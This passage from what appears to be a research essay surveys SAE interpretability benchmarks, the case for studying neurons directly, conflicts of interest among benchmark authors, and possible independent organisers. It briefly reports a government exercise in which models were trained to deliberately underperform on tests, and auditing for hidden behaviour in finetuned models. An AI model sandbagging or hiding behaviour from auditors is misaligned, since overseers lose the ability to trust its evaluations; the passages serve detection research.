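While some researchers argue about how to compare SAEs, others have begun to question whether SAEs are needed. The sparsity result from Arora and colleagues had already weakened the case for SAEs in MLP blocks. In October, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a much broader challenge to the belief that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's neurons without first untangling them.

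Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. These figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata warns against optimising the figures directly, so even the strongest advocate of neurons doesn't offer a score that could serve as a benchmark.

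The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few specialised MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a judge distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. That figure can't be compared with SAEBench's automated scores for SAE latents, because the models, judges, descriptions and mixtures of text all differ. As with latents, testing against random text may also give overly broad descriptions scores that are too high.

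Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in text about two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so it misses this shared effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

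In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried neurons on practical tasks. They report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in finetuned models, a task on which Anthropic's SAEs had not reliably helped. The targets were different, so this isn't a direct comparison of neurons and SAEs.

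*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is an early challenge to the claims about neurons. It repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's headline figure of 8% also left out an expert that is always active, and including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. These results don't settle whether each neuron is readable, but following what a large model does with one token would require reading a great many of them.

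testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post doesn't test this, but the question applies to SAEs as well, since Smith and colleagues found that SAE probes lost accuracy on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The recent work also concerns only MLP blocks, so it does little to replace SAEs in the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place.

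Still, many researchers may stop using SAEs, which makes a benchmark that covers only SAEs less worthwhile. In the upkeep example, if 15 of the 20 groups stop using them, the benefit to the field falls from 40 weeks to ten, which only just covers the work. Some tools are already expanding beyond SAEs. On 9 November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced that the site, which hosts SAEBench's results, had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

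Parts of SAEBench could be adapted too. Sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL can work with any list of units that have activation strengths, and *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* has already used the suite for features that don't come from an SAE. Absorption could also be measured for neurons, though the metric relies on picking a "main latent", which assumes that a concept should have one. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are harder to include because they produce paragraphs of text and have no latents to count, ablate or probe. Only tests that set a task and leave the method open, such as an audit for a planted flaw, can compare all three.

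## Who runs the benchmarks now, and who else could

No committee or institution is responsible for deciding whether to extend SAEBench to neurons or drop the two measures that failed the audit. The researchers who wrote the benchmarks are best placed to decide, but several of them also invent SAE designs.

### Authors, money and upkeep

SAEBench came out of MATS, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Karvonen, Rager and Chanin were fellows there. The paper has 15 authors, including five joint first authors: Karvonen and Rager, who list themselves as independent, and Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom of Decode Research, a small non-profit that builds interpretability software. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Samuel Marks of Anthropic supervised. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Nanda, Marks, Karvonen and Rager designed the suite and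 chose its measures. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the work, and the cloud-computing company Lambda granted Karvonen computing time.

Karvonen keeps the code in a personal GitHub account, and Decode Research publishes the results on its website, Neuronpedia. In the beta announcement, Karvonen and colleagues ask anyone who thinks an evaluation is missing to email them and contribute it. The measure that did best in the audit, sae-probes, also has its own repository.

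Whoever controls one repository could remove SCR and TPP in an afternoon, or put a warning beside them. The documentation for *SAE Bench* includes no procedure for this and doesn't specify who would decide. It offers a frozen copy of the code that reproduces the paper's results, so anyone who needed an SCR score to compare new results with old ones could still compute it. This weakens the main argument for keeping bad measures, which is that researchers need such comparisons.

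Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin lists University College London, MATS and Decode Research as affiliations, and Garriga-Alonso lists MATS. *SynthSAEBench* credits MATS and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, with supporting Chanin. The benchmark extends SAELens, a library for training SAEs that Bloom, Tigges and Chanin helped write. Decode Research hosts the benchmark's standard synthetic model.

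MIB is more of a university project. Mueller and colleagues are a team of 23, mostly academics, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, the European Research Council, OpenAI and Google. They promise a "living benchmark" that will change as the field does. The eight organisers of the 2025 competition came from seven universities.

The three teams are not independent. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both SAEBench and MIB. Aaron Mueller, who co-led MIB, worked with Marks and Karvonen to write the library that SAEBench uses to train its SAEs. None of the benchmarks seems to have a paid maintainer or money set aside for upkeep.

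### Inventors who rank their own designs

SAEBench's authors helped invent five of the seven designs that it compares:

| Design | SAEBench authors among its inventors |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Karvonen, Nanda |
| BatchTopK | Nanda |
| JumpReLU | Arthur Conmy, Nanda |
| Gated | Conmy, Nanda |
| P-anneal | Karvonen, Rager, Marks |
| TopK | None (OpenAI) |
| ReLU | None (Anthropic's recipe) |

That is weak evidence of bias, because the authors had helped create five of the seven designs on the list, so a winner picked at random would have been one of theirs five times out of seven. P-anneal provides better evidence, and it points against bias. Three of the four people who chose SAEBench's measures had invented it, yet it came second to last on reconstruction at low L0. Matryoshka SAEs were also added to the suite after most of the measures on which they lead.

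A less deliberate bias is harder to rule out, because the team trained every SAE in the comparison and people usually know how to get the best results from a design they invented. This advantage can be large enough to change a conclusion, since the beta's results for ReLU SAEs reversed once the team found a better training recipe. If each design's inventors had submitted their own SAEs, trained within a fixed budget, nobody would have had to rely on a rival's tuning.

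MIB has the same problem. Atticus Geiger, its other co-leader, invented DAS, the method that did best among MIB's baselines for finding causal variables. Arad and colleagues single out a team in the 2025 competition, led by Yaniv Nikankin, for especially strong results on one of the circuit metrics. Nikankin is an MIB author, and the team included two of the competition's organisers.

Chanin's position is the most complicated. He co-wrote SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, then used the second to find fault with the first. A suspicious reader could point out that he had a rival benchmark to promote and that his audit ends by calling for better benchmarks. Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda had developed the two measures he told researchers to abandon. He didn't audit absorption, which he had discovered with colleagues and helped implement in SAEBench. A few months later he co-wrote a paper that tested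 a new SAE design with two of the measures his audit had favoured.

On the other hand, the audit undermined a benchmark that Chanin had co-authored. Few outsiders knew the code well enough to do the work, or had a large synthetic model ready to test it with. He and Garriga-Alonso had already written that synthetic tests should complement, not replace, tests on language models. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one flaw and isn't meant to measure general quality, which is a fair reason. He also published his code and SAEs.

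The second reading has more evidence behind it. Two of the audit's three tests don't use SynthSAEBench, and anyone with enough computing time can check that TPP falls as an SAE trains on Gemma-2-2B. The conflict matters more for results that depend on choices Chanin made alone, such as how to imitate SCR on synthetic data. It also matters because he left out absorption. Much of the case for Matryoshka SAEs now depends on that measure, since SCR and TPP can no longer support it, but it has not had the same scrutiny. Someone who didn't invent it should probably audit it next.

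SAEBench had been out for more than a year before anyone tested it this thoroughly. Nobody was responsible for testing it, so this happened only because Chanin, one of its authors, chose to do it.

### Designing, running and calibrating

Running a benchmark involves three jobs, and a person who is well suited to one may be a poor choice for another.

| Job | Decisions | Skills | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
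| Designing | Which abilities count, and how to test them | Knowledge of SAEs, their flaws and their uses | Revising the list of tests |
| Running | Which entries to accept, and what each one scored | Software engineering, data security | Holding the test data, limiting attempts |
| Calibrating | Floors, ceilings, number of seeds, smallest meaningful gap | Statistics, experimental design | Seeing all the data, retiring a measure |

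Designing a benchmark involves value judgements. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". People who invent SAE designs should be involved, because they know where SAEs fail. Chanin and colleagues, for instance, found feature absorption by studying latents closely and then built a test for it. Inventors might choose tests that suit their own designs, but other researchers can read the list of tests and object to it. The risk is also smaller if the benchmark's designers fix the list, the L0 range and the number of ablated latents before they see any results.

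Researchers run SAEBench on their own machines and choose which results to report. This is convenient and probably one reason for SAEBench's popularity, but a researcher could rerun a noisy test until it gave a good score and no one would know. MIB's organisers, by contrast, run the tests for entrants.

Calibration needs the most independence, because the calibrator may have to tell colleagues that their measure doesn't work. Chanin had the skills and did most of this job for SAEBench, but his audit was only advisory, and other researchers went on using SCR and TPP. He also lists repairs for the remaining measures, though no one is responsible for making them: more datasets and more varied ones, more reliable training of the probes inside each test, and a reproducible way to choose latents in place of random sampling.

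Computing is a small part of the cost. Suppose 20 groups a year each submitted 18 SAEs, one for each combination of six L0 values and three training seeds. At 115 minutes per SAE, SAEBench would need about 690 hours on a consumer graphics card, or a few hundred dollars of rented time. Repeating the audit's scoring would take up to 650 hours on an H100, or about $2,000 at $3 an hour. Together they would cost less than a month's pay for a research engineer. Most of the money would go to paying people to write new test data, answer entrants' questions, fix the software and investigate odd results.

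### Contests run by academics

CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, is the best model for separating these jobs. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have gathered protein structures that laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published, so competitors can't look up the answers. Independent assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, biologists accepted the result quickly, largely because they trusted the contest.

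An SAE contest could copy CASP's separate assessors and anonymous entries, but hidden answers would be harder to obtain. CASP gets them from experiments on proteins, whereas no experiment will soon reveal a language model's true features. An organiser could hide only answers that somebody has made, such as a flaw planted in a model or the features of a synthetic dataset.

SynthSAEBench would suit such a contest well. Its standard model is public, which is why Claude could fit a design to it so closely, but the toolkit can generate others with different hierarchies and correlations. Entrants could submit their training code, and an organiser could run it on ten synthetic models that nobody else had seen, which would reveal any design that had overfitted to the public model. With 20 entrants and three seeds each, this would take 600 training runs of up to 20 minutes, or at most 200 hours on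 an H100.

CASP also shows that prestige doesn't guarantee funding. Its grant from the US National Institutes of Health ran out in 2025, leaving the contest's future in doubt.

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues ran an interpretability contest with planted answers for the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The image classifier they used contained trojans, which are hidden rules that make it give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears. Entrants used interpretability tools to produce pictures of what the network was responding to, and crowdworkers tried to identify each trojan from the pictures. The contest report features four entries, one of which set a new record, though people still couldn't identify trojans reliably.

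Two things about this design are worth copying. The score measured whether a tool helped someone who didn't already know the answer, and the people whose judgement decided the score had no stake in any of the tools. But a small academic team had to do everything else, and the contest doesn't seem to have become a regular event.

BlackboxNLP has more continuity because it is an annual workshop with a publisher and an audience. Entrants get a short paper and a place to present it. But the workshop relies on volunteers who also have other roles. Seven of the eight organisers of the 2025 competition also edited the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, and several had written MIB. A workshop also has to offer something new each year, and BlackboxNLP moved on to a different challenge in 2026. An academic shared task can therefore run one round of a benchmark well, but is poorly suited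 to maintaining it for a decade.

### Non-profits and the companies that pay them

A non-profit can employ someone to do the dull work. Decode Research is the obvious candidate because it already hosts SAEBench's results and SynthSAEBench's standard model. But four SAEBench co-authors, including Chanin, have been affiliated with it, so it would be better placed to run the tests than to judge whether they work.

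FrontierMath shows how a non-profit can lose trust. The non-profit Epoch AI released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept most of them secret. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and conceded that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

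Benchmarks can still accept companies' money. MIB already has funding from OpenAI and Google, and it is hard to see who else would pay for tests on large models. But a funder shouldn't see the private data, and the organiser should publish the terms of the grant before anyone posts a score. If a company must have access to the private data, the organiser needs a second set that the company has never seen.

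Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by having visitors vote between two anonymous answers, began as an academic project and later became a company. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so here too the people who knew enough to audit a benchmark had a stake in it.

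Private attempts let researchers raise their scores by reporting only their luckiest run. If 27 entries are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best one will on average score two standard deviations above the mean. Repeated runs of SAEBench's original one-latent probing test on the same SAE have a standard deviation of 0.009. A researcher who ran it 27 times and reported the highest score would therefore gain about 0.018 without changing the SAE, and papers on new SAE designs often claim improvements of a similar size. Organisers can prevent this by allowing one official run per entry, choosing the seed themselves, and publishing every result, including any that an entrant wants to withdraw.

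### Consortia, governments and AI laboratories

MLCommons, an industry consortium, shows how competitors can check each other's results. It runs MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines, but they must follow detailed rules and let other entrants review their submissions before publication. For the training tests, they must repeat each run several times, and the official score leaves out the fastest and slowest runs. MLCommons also replaces tests as they go out of date.

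SAE researchers could adopt MLPerf's repeated runs and peer review now, but the rest of its approach depends on money. Chip makers pay for MLPerf and scrutinise each other's entries because customers compare the numbers before spending large sums. Few people buy SAEs, and the laboratories that train the largest ones don't compete on SAE quality. Companies have little reason to form a consortium now, though one might make sense if customers or regulators began asking for evidence about models' internals.

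Government institutes have the staff and legal standing to keep data secret for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face recognition this way. Developers send in their software, and the institute runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates. For SAEs, an institute could keep labelled texts, synthetic models and planted flaws private.

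Britain's AI Security Institute has already done something close to the last of these. In a 2025 exercise, one team trained models to deliberately do badly on tests, and another tried to tell them apart from models without that training, partly by examining their internals. An institute like this could easily include SAEs among the tools it compares. It is less likely to care whether BatchTopK scores 0.01 higher than JumpReLU, and its priorities can change when the government does.

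The AI laboratories have the most expertise, the most computing power and the only access to their own models. But if they ran the benchmark, they would be evaluating their own work. This conflict of interest matters more for a laboratory than for an academic because a laboratory could use a good score as part of its argument that a model is safe to release.

Karvonen and colleagues have one strong claim to keep running SAEBench, which is their record of correcting mistakes. When better training changed their findings about ReLU SAEs, they put a notice above the original post saying that new results had altered some of its conclusions, and left the old text in place. They also accepted sae-probes, a stronger version of one of their own tests. But they have moved on to other projects, so maintenance would depend on their goodwill.

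No single organiser is good at all three jobs of designing, running and calibrating a shared benchmark. Researchers who work on SAEs are the best designers, and a workshop or a small non-profit could run the tests. Calibration should go to someone who has no SAE entered in the benchmark and no measure included in it, which rules out most of the people who have done it so far.

### No one has proposed an organiser

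The field has discussed the need for benchmarks much more than who should maintain them. The fullest statement of that need is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put together with funding from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation. Its 29 authors include people from all three benchmark teams: Bloom, Conmy and Nanda from SAEBench, Garriga-Alonso from SynthSAEBench and Geiger from MIB.

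Sharkey and colleagues call for better benchmarks and for comparisons with methods that don't use interpretability. They also cite critics who argue that researchers have graded interpretability tools "on their own curve". They note that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, and that the field depends heavily on company research teams. This is a good argument for an independent organiser, but they don't appear to propose one or say who should pay for it.

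No funder or government institute seems to have publicly offered to run an SAE benchmark either. At the end of their papers, Karvonen and colleagues ask others to add measures in SAEBench's format, Arad and colleagues ask for more entries to MIB, and Chanin hopes that the audit will prompt further work. None of the papers makes anyone responsible for retiring a measure that fails.

Open Philanthropy, under its new name, may be in the best position to change this because it has already partly funded two of the benchmarks. A funder can make upkeep a condition of a grant, pay for an outside audit, or ask applicants who propose a new SAE design to report a fixed set of scores. These would cost little compared with the research. The risk is that the field would adopt one foundation's idea of a good SAE, so the foundation has good reason to pay for calibration and leave the design to others.

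### Getting access to frontier models

For now, even a well-run public benchmark would mostly test SAEs on small models. SAEBench's own SAEs and MIB's tasks use models no larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Laboratories have trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and several Claude models. Outsiders can't score those SAEs because the tests need activations, and only the laboratory can run the model to record them.

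Sharkey and colleagues suggest that the field should agree on a few models to study in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies and mice. The ideal model would be open, cheap to run and representative of many systems, with public training data and several versions trained from different seeds. Pythia meets most of these conditions, but the 160-million-parameter version was too weak for several of SAEBench's measures. Gemma-2-2B is strong enough, but Google hasn't released its training data. Frontier models fail nearly all of these conditions, but they are the systems people are worried about, which matters most for safety. Small models have advantages, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on them could reward methods that don't generalise to more important settings.

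There is already some evidence that the choice of model affects rankings. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on SCR appeared on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. The size gap between Gemma-2-2B and a frontier model is probably much larger than the gap between Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, so the rankings may not hold on frontier models.

Larger open models would narrow the gap. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) provides SAEs for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Goodfire's work on neurons used an open model with 35 billion. An organiser could add models of this size without anyone's permission, though training a full set of baseline SAEs for each would cost far more than it did for Gemma-2-2B.

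A laboratory could run the public tests on its own frontier models and report the scores. This is the easiest arrangement but also the easiest to abuse, because the laboratory could try several settings and publish the best result. An organiser could make the scores more trustworthy by sending the laboratory secret test texts. The laboratory would use them once, on SAEs it had already named, and the organiser would then publish the texts. Evaluators from a government institute could instead work inside the laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, which would be more reliable but slower to arrange.

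A laboratory could also answer the most useful question, whether public research on small models carries over to large ones, without giving anyone access to its model. It could train five SAE designs on a frontier model, using a recipe agreed in advance, and publish only their ranking on a reliable measure. An organiser could then compare this with the ranking on Gemma-2-2B. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly only 1 time in 120, so a match would be good evidence that the research carries over, at least for that measure. If the rankings were very different, the laboratory would learn that it can't rely on public leaderboards to choose its own SAEs.
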